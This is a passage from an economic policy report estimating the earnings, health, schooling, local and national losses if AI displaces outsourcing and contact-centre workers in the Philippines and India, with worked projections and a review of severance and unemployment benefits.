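Little research exists on entry scars in developing countries, and most of it comes from Latin America. *Employment in Crisis* describes a 2012 study by Cruces, Ham and Viollaz, which found that wages fell sharply for Brazilians who met a downturn early in their working lives, but that the effect soon faded. Because few Latin American surveys follow the same people for years, the researchers compared groups of people born at the same time.

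In *Lasting Scars*, Alves and Varvasino (2022) found that people in 18 Latin American countries who entered the labour market when unemployment was high were later more likely to be unemployed or self-employed farmers, and less likely to own a firm. These differences persisted for at least ten years. One possible reason is that high unemployment discourages young people from moving to cities, which can determine where they live and what they do long afterward. Another is that people who want to start a business often can't borrow the money.

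These results suggest that wage data alone can miss much of the harm. A young woman who would have moved from a provincial town to a contact centre in Cebu may instead stay and work on her family's land, and her loss would not appear in payroll records or wage surveys. The two Latin American studies measure the effects of general downturns rather than of a single industry that stops hiring. Still, they make it risky to assume that the lasting losses from entering a weak job market would be as small in the Philippines or India as the lower American estimates.

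## How much could a displaced worker lose over ten years?

An outsourcing worker who earns 440,000 pesos a year could lose about 710,000 pesos, or 1.6 years of pay, in the ten years after displacement. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Most agents earn less than 440,000 pesos a year, and other plausible assumptions give losses from about four months' pay to almost three years' pay. Every percentage in the projection is either an assumption or based on workers in other industries or countries.

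### The formula

The projection adds up the gap between two earnings paths:

Loss = Σₜ₌₁…₁₀ (Bₜ − Aₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Aₜ = fₜ · Fₜ + iₜ · Iₜ + nₜ · 0

- t is the number of years since the job loss.
- Bₜ is what the worker could expect to earn in year t without the displacement. It is an average over everything that might have happened, including quitting, falling ill or losing the job later.
- Aₜ is what the worker can expect to earn in year t after the displacement.
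- fₜ, iₜ and nₜ are the chances of being in formal work, informal work and no work. They add up to 1.
- Fₜ and Iₜ are a year's pay in formal and informal work. People without work earn nothing, hence the zero.
- r is the discount rate.

All amounts are adjusted for inflation. The formula counts only earnings, so severance pay and help from relatives don't reduce the loss.

### One case in full

The illustration uses a discount rate of 5% and holds Bₜ constant at 440,000 pesos. The worker loses 35% of that in the first year, and the loss shrinks to 15% by the fifth.

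To illustrate the first-year loss, suppose the worker has a 60% chance of formal work at 90% of the old pay, a 22% chance of informal work at half the old pay, and an 18% chance of no work. Expected earnings are then 0.60 × 396,000 + 0.22 × 220,000 = 286,000 pesos, which is 154,000 less than before. By year five, the chances might be 82%, 14% and 4%, with formal jobs paying 95% of the old wage. The loss would then be about 15%.

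| Year | Loss as a share of old pay | Loss in pesos | Discounted loss in pesos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 154,000 | 146,700 |
| 2 | 30% | 132,000 | 119,700 |
| 3 | 25% | 110,000 | 95,000 |
| 4 | 20% | 88,000 | 72,400 |
| 5 to 10 | 15% | 66,000 a year | 275,600 in all |
| Total | | 880,000 | about 709,000 |

The discounted ten-year loss is 1.61 years of pay. Davis and von Wachter leave the first year undiscounted, and doing the same here would raise the total to 1.69 years. Their totals for American men also cover 20 years, so they aren't directly comparable with this one. If the 15% loss lasted another ten years, it would add 0.7 years of pay.

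The assumed 35% loss lies between the first-year losses of American men laid off in good times and those laid off in recessions. The assumed 15% loss matches what displaced German workers were still losing after ten years. Both groups had been in their jobs for at least three years, so these assumptions are fairly pessimistic for a typical agent.

Losses also vary widely between workers. In year five of the illustration, the average loss is 15%, but most people lose 5%, while 14 in 100 lose half their pay and 4 in 100 lose all of it. In the American evidence, by contrast, Davis and von Wachter report that the median loss was about the same as the average.

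The 440,000 pesos is the Philippine Statistics Authority's 2021 figure for average annual pay across the whole outsourcing industry, or about 36,700 pesos a month. That is closer to the 43,676 pesos that Sinaking reports for information and communications, the best-paid industry in 2024, than to an agent's pay, which is probably about 25,000 pesos. At 25,000 pesos a month, the same percentages give a loss of about 484,000 pesos.

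### A mild case, a severe case and an Indian case

In the mild case, a 24-year-old in Manila has been an agent for 18 months and earns 240,000 pesos a year. She loses her account, goes two months without pay and then finds another outsourced job that pays 5% less. She loses 21% of a year's pay in the first year. Her later losses of 2% to 4% are rounded from what Pinho Neto and colleagues found for Brazilians with three to five years of tenure who returned to formal jobs. Over ten years she loses 87,000 pesos, or a little over four months' pay.

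Her loss stays that small only if the second job lasts. Davis and von Wachter note that displaced Americans had less stable jobs for up to ten years. If she lost the second job in year four and went through the same sequence again, her total loss would rise to about 154,000 pesos.

The severe case is a team leader in Bacolod who has worked at the same firm for 16 years and earns 480,000 pesos a year. He spends six months on floating status, without pay, while contact centres across the city are cutting jobs. He then takes work that pays 20% less, so he loses 60% of his pay in the first year. Nearshore Americas reports a small layoff of this kind in Bacolod in late 2024, when a firm dismissed more than 120 workers days after equipping its contact centre with AI.

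For later years, the closest evidence comes from displaced Brazilians with more than 15 years of tenure. In the second year, they were 41 percentage points less likely than comparison workers to have a formal job, and those who had one earned 18% less. These figures would imply an average loss of 31% if everyone without a formal job earned half their old pay, and 51% if they earned nothing. By year five, the same two assumptions give losses of 24% and 37%. In the severe case, which assumes a loss of 50% in the second year and 30% from the fifth year on, the team leader loses about 1.4 million pesos, or 2.9 years of pay.

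The Indian case is an agent in Bengaluru who earns 300,000 rupees a year. The agent's pay and chances of finding work are assumptions. In the first year, the agent has a 50% chance of formal work at 90% of the old pay, a 30% chance of informal work at half the old pay, and a 20% chance of no work. From the second year, the chances are 70%, 25% and 5%, and formal work pays 95% of the old pay.

These chances are worse than those in the Philippine illustration because other office jobs in India may be shrinking too. In NITI Aayog's low forecast, employment in technology services falls from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million in 2031. The Indian agent loses about 541,000 rupees, or 1.8 years of pay. If a study counted informal earnings as zero, its estimate of the loss would be about 837,000 rupees, or 55% higher.

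| Case | Yearly pay | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Years 5–10 | Ten-year loss | In years of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 240,000 pesos | 21% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 87,000 pesos | 0.4 |
| Illustration | 440,000 pesos | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 709,000 pesos | 1.6 |
| Severe | 480,000 pesos | 60% | 50% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 1.4 million pesos | 2.9 |
| Indian | 300,000 rupees | 40% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 541,000 rupees | 1.8 |

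The mild case describes one worker who finds a similar job. It is not the average for young agents, because some agents like her would end up in informal work.

### Which assumption matters most?

The size of the lasting earnings loss affects the ten-year total most. The table changes one assumption in the 440,000-peso illustration at a time.

| Assumption changed | Lower result | Higher result |
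|---|---|---|
| Lasting loss from year five: 5% or 25% | 526,000 pesos | 893,000 pesos |
| Discount rate: 8% or 3% | 632,000 pesos | 770,000 pesos |
| First-year loss: 25% or 45% | 667,000 pesos | 751,000 pesos |

An extra loss of ten percentage points in each of years five through ten adds more than four times as much to the ten-year total as the same extra loss in the first year alone, because it recurs for six years. But the first year is easier to study, and most evidence from poorer countries covers no more than five years after displacement.

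The lasting loss depends mainly on how many people return to formal work. If ten more workers in every hundred held informal jobs instead of formal ones from year five on, the average annual loss would rise by 4.5 percentage points, adding 0.2 years of pay to the ten-year total. If those ten had no work, the total would rise by 0.4 years of pay.

The pay cut that the same person would take in informal work is less certain. Engbom, Gonzaga and colleagues (2022), using Brazilian data from 1985 to 2018, found that identical workers earn significantly less in informal work and that their earnings vary more. The illustration's assumption that informal work pays half of an agent's old wage is based on the Philippine wage gap between contact centres and shop or cleaning work, and part of that gap reflects differences between the workers. If former agents earned 70% of their old pay in informal work,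 the loss in the illustration would be smaller.

A worker's pay before displacement affects the loss in pesos nearly as much as the size of the lasting loss does, but it doesn't change the loss measured in years of pay. The Philippine Statistics Authority's 2022 survey puts average yearly pay at 334,524 pesos in administrative and support services, the sector that includes call centres. A worker who earned that much would lose 539,000 pesos over ten years, while an agent who earned 240,000 pesos a year would lose 387,000.

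Pay growth matters more for young workers. Davis and von Wachter found that displaced American men aged 21 to 30 lost 2.1 years of their old pay, compared with 1.2 years for men aged 31 to 40. Measured against what they would otherwise have earned, the losses were much closer, at 9.8% and 7.7%, because a young man's earnings would normally have grown well beyond his old pay. If pay in the illustration would have grown by 3% a year and each percentage loss applied to that higher pay, the loss would be 783,000 pesos.

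Davis and von Wachter report that estimated losses shrink by about a quarter when the comparison group includes people who quit or lost jobs at firms without a mass layoff. They think the larger estimates are more accurate for the long-serving men they studied, but the smaller ones suit contact centres better because turnover there is high. Cutting the illustrated loss by a quarter would reduce it to about 530,000 pesos.

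### Two biases in the borrowed evidence

Most mass-layoff studies cover workers with longer tenure than most agents have, so they probably overstate agents' losses. In Davis and von Wachter's estimates, men with at least six years in the job lost 2.0 years of pay, compared with 1.7 for all men with at least three years. The differences by tenure are larger in Brazil, where the shortfall in formal employment five years after displacement was 13 percentage points for workers with three to five years of tenure, 14 for those with five to ten, and 18 for those with ten to fifteen.

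The Brazilian results for the shortest-tenure group allow a rough correction. In year five, the 13-point shortfall costs about 6% of average pay if people without formal jobs earn half their old wage. Adding the 1.6% wage loss among everyone else brings the total to about 8%. Similar calculations give 13% for year two, 10% for year three and 9% for year four. If the first-year loss stays at the illustration's 35% and the 8% loss lasts until year ten, the total loss is about 0.9 years of pay, not 1.6. It would be 1.4 years if people outside formal work earned nothing. Even 0.9 years may be too high for an agent with only a year or two in the job.

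The other bias makes the borrowed loss estimates too low, because workers in most of these studies could still look for the same kind of job elsewhere. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, which models the cost of job loss in the United States, separates displaced workers who switch occupation from those who stay in the same one, because the two groups' earnings recover differently.

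The average loss therefore depends on how many workers can stay in their occupation. Suppose, for illustration, that those who stay lose 10% of their pay and those who switch lose 25%. If half can stay, the average loss is 17.5%. If only a fifth can, it rises to 22%, although neither group's loss has changed.

The Goldman Sachs study that Lichtenberg describes gives a rough estimate of this effect. Over ten years, technology-displaced Americans fell 5 percentage points further behind than other displaced workers, which roughly doubled their loss. Adding 5 points to each year's loss in the Brazilian calculation raises the total from 0.9 to 1.3 years of pay, while doubling each year's loss raises it to 1.9 years.

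Both adjustments are crude. The 5-point gap probably opened gradually, so adding it from the first year is too much, and some Brazilian workers had probably already lost jobs to technology. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out. For an average agent, a range of 0.9 to 1.9 years of pay is more defensible than a single figure, and the illustration's 1.6 years falls in the upper half of that range.

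### If AI also lowers pay for those who stay

The loss from displacement is smaller if AI also reduces the pay of agents who keep their jobs, because Bₜ falls. Suppose AI would have cut the worker's pay in the old job by 10%, from 440,000 to 396,000 pesos, for all ten years. If earnings after displacement stay the same, the measured loss drops from 709,000 to about 370,000 pesos. The worker still loses the other 340,000 pesos because of AI, but so do colleagues who kept their jobs.

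The loss is also smaller if the job would have disappeared anyway. If the client was certain to automate the account three years later, and the worker would then have suffered the same sequence of losses, losing the job now rather than then costs only about 207,000 pesos over the ten years. A study that compares displaced agents with agents who lose their jobs soon afterward would therefore find only a small loss, even if both groups had lost a lot of income.

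Being laid off early could help, because the first agents to leave can apply for clerical jobs before thousands of others do. If agents laid off later had large enough losses, early leavers would earn more than they did, and the measured cost of early displacement would be negative.

To measure AI's total effect on agents' pay, researchers would need a comparison group with similar schooling whose pay AI has not affected, and such a group is hard to find.

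### National totals

A national total should count people who are laid off separately from people who are never hired, because the two groups lose different amounts. The small Philippine scenario uses the low end of the official industry forecast, which implies about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2028 than in 2025, and assumes that all the lost jobs are in contact centres. Attrition could cover the whole cut, but account closures would still displace some people, so the scenario assumes 10,000 to 20,000 layoffs.

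The large scenario is a stress test in which contact centres and related services lose 500,000 jobs, or 30% of the 1.68 million that IBPAP counts. It assumes that 30% of workers leave their employer each year and half of them move to a rival, so the industry loses 15% of its workers a year without layoffs. Firms would have to lay off about 250,000 people if the cut took one year, but only about 35,000 if it were spread over two.

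The table applies these losses per person:

- Laid-off people in the small scenarios lose 0.9 to 1.9 years of pay, or 270,000 to 570,000 pesos at an agent's wage of 300,000 pesos a year.
- Laid-off people in the large scenarios lose 1.4 to 3.0 years of pay. Davis and von Wachter's estimates are 2.50 years for men displaced in recessions and 1.59 in expansions, and the range for the small scenarios rises here in the same proportion.
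- People never hired in the small scenarios lose 18% to 60% of one year's pay, the range from research on starting work in a recession. For them, a year's pay is 240,000 pesos.
- People never hired in the large scenarios lose 0.6 to 1.2 years of pay. The upper figure applies if half of them spend ten years in shop jobs that pay 31% less and the others lose nothing.

The Indian rows use the same multiples, with assumed pay of 300,000 rupees for both groups. The small group is based on NITI Aayog's low forecast, which implies 200,000 to 700,000 fewer customer service jobs by 2031, and on the assumption that one in ten of those lost jobs leads to a layoff.

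| Scenario | People laid off | Their total loss | People never hired | Their total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, small | 10,000–20,000 | 3–11 billion pesos | 20,000–30,000 | 1–4 billion pesos |
| Philippines, large, over two years | 35,000 | 15–32 billion pesos | 465,000 | 67–134 billion pesos |
| Philippines, large, within one year | 250,000 | 105–225 billion pesos | 250,000 | 36–72 billion pesos |
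| India, small | 20,000–70,000 | 5–40 billion rupees | 180,000–630,000 | 10–113 billion rupees |
| India, large, within one year | 300,000–375,000 | 126–338 billion rupees | 300,000–375,000 | 54–135 billion rupees |

The speed of the cut largely determines who bears the loss. Both large scenarios involve the loss of 500,000 Philippine jobs. Most of the loss falls on people who never get an outsourcing job if the cut takes two years, but on laid-off workers if it happens within one. The faster cut also costs more in total, because a layoff costs a worker more than missing out on a first job.

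Current evidence is much closer to the small scenarios. A June 2026 review by the International Labour Organization, cited in The Straits Times, concluded that large-scale displacement from AI remains limited. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 6% to 7% of American workers over a decade. The same share of Philippine contact centre and related workers would be 100,000 to 118,000 people. But the American estimate covers many occupations with little exposure to AI, so the share in customer service could be much higher.

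The number of layoffs would be hard to establish even after they happened. Ammachchi writes that Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs because announcements can attract regulators' attention. The size of the industry is also disputed. If the official count were right, the totals for the large Philippine scenarios would be about 40% smaller.

The table probably underestimates the number of people never hired, because it counts only one person for each job that firms leave unfilled. Turnover in the industry is high, so several people could have held each job over time.

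The totals also leave out agents who keep their jobs at lower pay, who would far outnumber those laid off. In the large Philippine scenario, if the 1.18 million remaining workers earned an average of 300,000 pesos a year, a 5% pay cut would cost them about 18 billion pesos a year. Over ten years, the discounted loss would be about 137 billion pesos, more than the lower estimate for all 250,000 layoffs.

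## What would the losses do to families, cities and national economies?

Large-scale displacement would also harm people other than the agents who lose their jobs. In Brazil, laid-off men were more likely to go to hospital and to die, and regions hit by import competition fell further behind for 20 years. The Philippines depends on contact centres much more than India does, so it has more to lose. But exports can keep growing while workers lose income, so national figures could look healthy even if many families were in trouble.

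### What one agent's pay supports

No survey seems to record how many relatives a typical agent supports. The effect on a household depends partly on what its other members earn. If an agent earning 25,000 pesos a month moves to a shop job that pays 13,800, a household that relies only on the agent's pay loses 45% of its income. If the agent's sister also earns 13,800, the household loses 29%.

Loan repayments and school fees make the same pay cut harder to absorb. If they come to 8,000 pesos a month, the single-earner household has 17,000 left for everything else before the job loss and 5,800 after it, a fall of two-thirds. The family then has to default, borrow more or take a child out of a fee-paying school. Relatives can help, as they did for the laid-off Ethiopian garment workers, but this moves part of the loss to other households. An agent who had been sending money to parents in the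 provinces could also stop doing so.

A displaced worker's husband or wife might look for work to make up the lost income. In Brazil this replaced little of it, according to *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2024).

### Health

Amorim and colleagues linked Brazilian payroll records to hospital admissions and deaths between 2002 and 2018, and compared people who lost jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who did not. Over the four years after a layoff, men's yearly risk of hospital admission rose by 33%. Up to eight years after the layoff, their cumulative mortality was 23% higher. The layoffs had no clear effect on women's admissions or deaths, although their income fell about as much as men's.

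The risk is small to begin with, so the 33% increase amounts to 0.1 percentage points, or about one extra admission a year for every 1,000 displaced men.

Deaths are harder to study than admissions. Everyone in the sample was alive at the time of the layoff, so the researchers couldn't check whether the two groups had similar death rates beforehand. Instead, they compared everyone employed at firms that later had mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at other firms. Death rates in the two sets of firms had followed similar paths before the layoffs.

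Accidents and assaults account for about half of the effect on men. Assaults cause 4.5% of deaths in Brazil, compared with 0.7% worldwide, so this part of the effect could be smaller in the Philippines or India. The rest comes from illness, particularly stress-related conditions such as heart disease. Being young may not protect agents much, since the effects in Brazil appeared across age groups and also among men with short tenure. But some displaced agents would stop working nights, which could improve their health.

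Lost income explains only part of the harm. Men expected to lose a lot of income had roughly the same overall increase in health problems as men expected to lose less. Amorim and colleagues also compared workers who received unemployment insurance with workers who were denied it because of small differences in their dismissal dates. For men over 35, the payments largely offset the first-year rise in hospital admissions for accidents and assaults. The payments had no clear effect on admissions for illness.

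Losing private health insurance doesn't explain the results either, because men who had never had it were affected similarly. Children of displaced men also went to hospital more often, but children of displaced women did not.

### Schooling

Jobs in outsourcing can change the lives of girls who are years away from applying for them. Jensen's *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?* tested this in villages 50 to 150 kilometres from Delhi, where almost nobody knew about the industry in 2003. Recruiters visited 80 randomly chosen villages once a year for three years. They told women about the jobs, explained how to apply and held practice interviews. Another 80 villages got no visits. Starting pay was often 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month, about twice what similarly educated people earned in other work.

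| Outcome after three years | Villages without recruiters | Effect of recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 6–17 enrolled in school | 76% | +5.0 points |
| Women aged 18–24 taking a training course | 0.5% | +2.8 points |
| Women aged 18–24 married | 71% | −5.1 points |
| Women aged 18–24 with a child | 43% | −5.7 points |

School-age girls also became better nourished, judging by their weight for their height and age. Boys' schooling and health did not change, which makes sense because the recruiters helped only women.

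Higher family income can't explain much of this. Total household spending did not change, and girls gained even in homes where no adult had enough schooling to get an outsourcing job. Jensen concludes that parents in those homes were responding to the jobs their daughters might get.

*Do IT service centers promote school enrollment?* (Oster and Steinberg, 2013) found a similar response without an experiment. Each new outsourcing centre in India raised primary school enrolment by 5%, but only within a few kilometres. An earlier version, *Do Call Centers Promote School Enrollment?* (Oster and Millett, 2010), used records from three southern states. The average school there had 144 pupils, so a 5% rise would be about seven more children. Enrolment rose by about 13% in English-language schools and did not change in schools that taught in local languages.

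Neither study covers what happens when a centre closes, so whether the gains would reverse is a matter of judgement. Children who have already learned English or finished school would keep what they learned. The risk is to younger children, whose parents have not yet decided how long to keep them in school.

These families responded to the prospect of a job, so a hiring freeze could discourage them even if no agent was laid off. A slow decline could have the same effect, because it would happen mostly through reduced hiring. Similarly, Adukia, Asher and Novosad found that new rural roads in India raised school enrolment most where nearby jobs rewarded education, and least where staying in school meant giving up good earnings. If the best jobs left near a village are in shops or on farms, education pays less there.

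But closing a centre could have a smaller effect than opening one. Oster and Millett suspect that new centres mainly made parents aware that educated people could get good jobs, and parents wouldn't forget this when one centre closed. India also has many more office jobs now than it had in 2003. The gains look most fragile where a contact centre is the only visible employer of educated young women and AI is also reducing other office work.

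### Shops, transport and offices

When a contact centre closes, nearby businesses lose customers. Food stalls and drivers who serve night shifts are especially vulnerable, since they have few other customers at 3am. Landlords also lose tenants. AMRO reports that 71% of the Philippines' 427 registered economic zones in 2024 were IT parks and centres, many housing outsourcing firms. The industry's published totals don't show how much it spends on rent in Manila or Cebu.

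Agents' wages account for only part of a contact centre's revenue. IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026) puts revenue in contact centres and business process work at $20,100 per worker in 2025. An agent on 300,000 pesos a year earns about $4,900, or about a quarter of that. The rest covers managers' pay, rent, electricity, software, taxes and profit, and only some of it is spent locally.

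Economists summarise these effects with a local jobs multiplier, the number of local service jobs that depend on each job serving customers elsewhere:

Local service jobs lost = m × outsourcing jobs lost

According to a French estimate for all industries that sell outside their area, each job lost leads to the loss of another 0.8 local jobs in places such as shops and restaurants. At that rate, a city that loses 2,000 outsourcing jobs would lose another 1,600 local jobs.

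The best Indian estimate is much larger. *India's Services Sector Growth* (Avdiu, Bagavathinathan and colleagues, 2023) studied 433 districts between 1998 and 2013. It found that a 10% increase in a district's jobs in tradable services, such as IT and shipping, led to a 4.2% increase in its local service jobs. Something else, such as a new airport, could have raised both kinds of jobs. To rule this out, the researchers used changes in world demand for tradable services, and predicted which districts would benefit based on the jobs each one already had.

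Those percentages imply 7.6 extra local jobs for each new tradable job, because India had about 18 local service jobs for every tradable one in 2013. One worker's spending could hardly support that many people, even in very small businesses. The districts that gained from foreign demand may have been growing for other reasons that the method didn't account for. The French figure is safer for an illustration, although it comes from a much richer country.

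The Indian study is more useful for showing who depends on the spending. The extra jobs appeared only in firms with ten or fewer workers, and women's employment grew about twice as much as men's in percentage terms. The gains seem to have come from households spending more, not from outsourcing firms buying more from local suppliers. If a decline works the same way, women with small shops and food businesses would be among the first to lose income.

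Job losses may not simply reverse the effects of job growth, however. A food stall owner may stay open but earn less, so income falls while the number of jobs hardly changes. Losing 2,000 jobs does less damage if most of the agents soon find other work and keep spending. Cheaper office space could attract other employers. If displaced agents take shop jobs that other people would have had, adding the full multiplier to the agents' own losses can count some of the harm twice.

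### How local losses can keep growing

A region's losses can grow over time, even though most of the mass-layoff studies show individual losses shrinking. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, studied regions of Brazil after the country cut its import tariffs in the early 1990s. In the regions with the largest tariff cuts, earnings in formal jobs fell relative to other regions, and the effect was three times as large after 20 years as after ten.

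An earlier version, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2014), in *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, explains the design. The average tariff fell from 30.5% to 12.8% between 1990 and 1995, but the cuts varied widely between industries. Clothing and rubber lost more than 30 percentage points of protection, while farming lost very little. In simplified form, the shock to region r was:

Shockᵣ = Σᵢ (share of region r's workers in industry i) × (tariff cut in industry i)

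A region with half its workers in clothing and half in farming would have a shock of about 15 points, while a farming region would have almost none. The tariff cuts closely followed a pattern of protection that dated from 1957, so the government had not based them on how each industry was doing in 1990.

The working-age population of the worst-hit regions barely changed, although economists had expected people to leave until wages evened out. Investment and employers gradually moved away or did not come, so demand for workers kept falling long after the tariff cuts ended. Many people were out of work in the first decade. Later, more of them had jobs, but these were informal.

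These results compare regions with each other, so they don't show that the worst-hit regions became poorer in absolute terms. They also concern factories, which take years to wear out. A contact centre rents its offices and can leave within months, so more of the loss might come at the start. Agents are also young and educated, so they should find it easier to move.

The danger is probably greatest in smaller Philippine cities. If Bacolod lost its contact centres, graduates might leave, and new employers might then choose a city with more graduates to hire. The ten-year projections of individual losses could be too optimistic for a city like that, because they assume that earnings stop getting worse after the first few years.

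### What a fall would mean for the Philippines

The Philippine industry earned $40.3 billion in 2025, according to IBPAP, and the Daily Tribune (2026) puts it at more than 8% of GDP. AMRO's figure of 8.2% for 2024 compares the industry's total revenue with GDP, but GDP counts only value added, which is revenue minus what a firm buys from other firms. Spending on electricity and rent in the Philippines still adds to GDP through other industries, but spending on imported software doesn't. The share of GDP that depends on outsourcing is therefore probably somewhat below 8%, before counting what the industry's workers spend.

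A 10% fall in revenue would remove about $4 billion, or 0.8% of GDP by the same measure. If a fifth of that revenue had gone on imports, the direct loss of GDP would be about 0.65%. Lower household spending would add to that loss, and displaced workers who found other jobs would reduce it. Even if revenue only stopped growing, GDP growth would slow, because an industry with revenue worth 8% of GDP that grows 5% a year adds as much as 0.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth, without adjusting for inflation.

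The loss of foreign currency is the larger worry. AMRO reports that outsourcing made up about 64% of the Philippines' services exports in 2024 and was the country's second-largest source of foreign currency, after money sent home by Filipinos abroad. The Philippines uses this currency to pay for imports and foreign debt. Losing $4 billion of it a year would tend to weaken the peso, making imported fuel and food more expensive for everyone.

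A weaker peso would also limit the damage. Clients pay in dollars and agents earn pesos, so a 10% fall in the peso's value could make Filipino agents nearly 10% cheaper for an American client, if their wages didn't rise. That might persuade some clients to delay automation. Families that receive money from abroad would get more pesos for each dollar. But an agent whose pay stayed the same could buy less with it.

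The government would lose income tax from displaced workers and sales tax on what they no longer bought. If it would have collected 15% of the lost domestic income in taxes, a $4 billion fall in outsourcing revenue would cost it roughly $0.5 billion a year. Corporate tax losses might be modest because many outsourcing firms receive tax incentives.

### Why India is less exposed

Outsourcing and IT together make up about as large a share of GDP in India as in the Philippines, but a much smaller share of employment. MacroScan's *Services Exports* estimates that these industries account for about 7.5% of India's GDP and 5.4 million of its 510 million jobs.

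| | Philippines | India |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing and IT compared with GDP | 8.2% | about 7.5% |
| Outsourcing and IT as a share of all jobs | 3.8% | about 1% |
| Customer service and related work as a share of all jobs | about 3.4% | 0.4% to 0.5% |

The last row combines AMRO's Philippine figures with NITI Aayog's estimate for India. The Philippine figure includes more back-office work, so the true gap is smaller than it looks but still large. Most of India's industry writes software or provides other IT services, so if AI replaced only customer service workers, the effect on the Indian economy as a whole would be very small.

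India also has other exports to rely on. The World Bank finds that India's goods exports are more varied than those of other developing countries and depend less on American and Chinese buyers. Trade is also a small part of India's economy.

This protection depends on AI not displacing software work too. India's services exports are much less varied than its goods exports, and MacroScan considers foreign currency the main benefit they bring. If AI let American companies write their own software cheaply, India could lose more export revenue than the Philippines in dollar terms. Even in a varied economy, an agent in Bengaluru who can't get work in another industry could lose as much as a Filipino agent, though that loss would barely affect national income.

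### How exports can rise while workers lose

An industry's employment equals its revenue divided by its revenue per worker. If the Philippine industry's revenue rose by 10% while its revenue per worker rose by 25%, employment would fall by 12%, from 1.89 million to about 1.66 million. A milder version of this has already happened in India, where technology exports grew while hiring slowed.

Who receives the extra revenue then matters more than the amount. The next table shows a hypothetical foreign-owned outsourcing firm before and after it adopts AI, assuming that its local suppliers use no imports.

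| Millions of dollars a year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 100 | 110 |
| Wages | 50 | 40 |
| Local suppliers | 20 | 18 |
| Imported software and AI | 10 | 27 |
| Profit for foreign owners | 20 | 25 |

Exports rise by 10%, but the firm's direct and indirect contribution to GDP (revenue minus imports) falls from $90 million to $83 million. Wages and payments to local suppliers, which stay in the country, fall from $70 million to $58 million. If the owners take their profits abroad, the country's net earnings of foreign currency fall by the same $12 million. A government that tracked only exports would miss these declines.

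The result would change if the remaining workers earned more because they do harder work, or if local firms supplied the AI. It would also change if clients demanded lower prices, in which case much of the gain would go to companies and customers in the United States. Export figures alone can't show which of these has happened.

### A model of AI and informal work

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a developing country where formal firms use machinery, workers and imported AI, while informal businesses use only labour. The model is set up to resemble a typical Latin American economy, with half of all work informal, and simulates a 1% fall in the price of AI.

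The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap workers for AI as prices change:

AI used per formal worker = constant × (wage / price of AI)^σ

If AI became 10% cheaper and wages stayed the same, firms would use 17% more AI per worker with σ at 1.5, so their spending on AI would rise relative to their wage bill. With σ at 0.8, they would use only 9% more, and their relative spending on AI would fall.

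With σ at 1.5, formal employment falls at first and people move into informal work. Average wages still rise, because cheaper AI makes the economy richer and people spend some of the extra income on informal services. With σ at 0.8, formal employment grows, and wages and investment rise more. Montes-Rojas and colleagues had no direct estimate of σ for Latin America, so they could model what each value would imply but not determine which is right. For a level 1 agent who resets passwords, 1.5 seems more realistic.

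The prediction that wages rise is little reassurance for displaced agents. The model assumes that people move instantly between formal and informal work and earn the same in both, which rules out lasting earnings losses. It also treats the whole population as one household, so it can't show some families losing while others gain.

The model's most serious omission for offshore customer service is that it leaves out foreign clients. In the model, cheaper AI lowers costs for the developing country's own firms and helps them produce more. But an American company can buy the AI itself and stop paying for agents in Manila. The Philippines would then lose both the jobs and the export revenue, without gaining the higher output that raises wages in the model.

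## Which forms of income support would reduce the losses?

Existing payments would help a laid-off agent through the first months without work but replace little of the pay lost later. A Filipino agent with four years' service could receive about five months' pay, or a quarter of an illustrative ten-year loss. An Indian agent could receive about half as much. Agents who can't find formal work would gain more from longer unemployment insurance, while those who find it at lower pay would gain more from wage insurance.

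### What a Filipino agent can claim

Severance pay in the Philippines is called separation pay, and the amount depends on the employer's legal reason for the layoff. Under the Labor Code, as reproduced in PNL Law's *Book Six Post Employment*, an employer that installs labour-saving devices or declares jobs redundant owes each dismissed worker one month's pay per year of service. An employer that cuts staff to prevent losses owes half a month's pay per year. The minimum is one month's pay in both cases, but the Code requires no payment when a firm closes because of serious losses.

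An agent with four years' service gets four months' pay if laid off for redundancy, but only two if laid off to prevent business losses. When a client leaves, the employer could plausibly give either reason, and the second is cheaper.

The legal reason for a layoff caused by AI may depend on who automates the work. According to LaborLaw.ph's *Installation of Labor-Saving Devices*, an employer that cites labor-saving devices must have introduced machinery, equipment or other devices in good faith and had no alternative to the layoffs. A contact centre that replaces agents with its own software might meet that test. If an American client automates the work in the United States, the Philippine employer hasn't installed any device. Redundancy would then fit better, and the separation pay is the same.

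The Social Security System (SSS), which insures private-sector workers, also pays an unemployment benefit. Claimants need at least 36 monthly contributions, 12 of them in the 18 months before the job loss, and can claim only once every three years. Contributions from earlier jobs count, but someone laid off from a first job after two years does not qualify.

The benefit is half the worker's average monthly salary credit, the pay on which contributions are due, for up to two months. SSS pays both months at once. When the benefit became law in 2019, the Senate of the Philippines put the maximum at 10,000 pesos a month, or 20,000 in all. SSS can recover some or all of the money from later benefits if the worker finds a job within two months.

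### What an Indian agent can claim

*The Industrial Relations Code, 2020* (India Code, 2020) has governed layoffs in India since November 2025. Its definition of a worker includes people in clerical, technical and operational jobs at any wage, so it should cover most agents. It excludes managers, and supervisors who earn more than 18,000 rupees a month, which probably rules out many team leaders.

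A worker dismissed after a year's continuous service is entitled to a month's notice, or pay in place of it, plus 15 days' average pay for each year of service. The employer should normally dismiss the newest workers in each job category first. These workers have the smallest entitlements, and those with less than a year's service have none.

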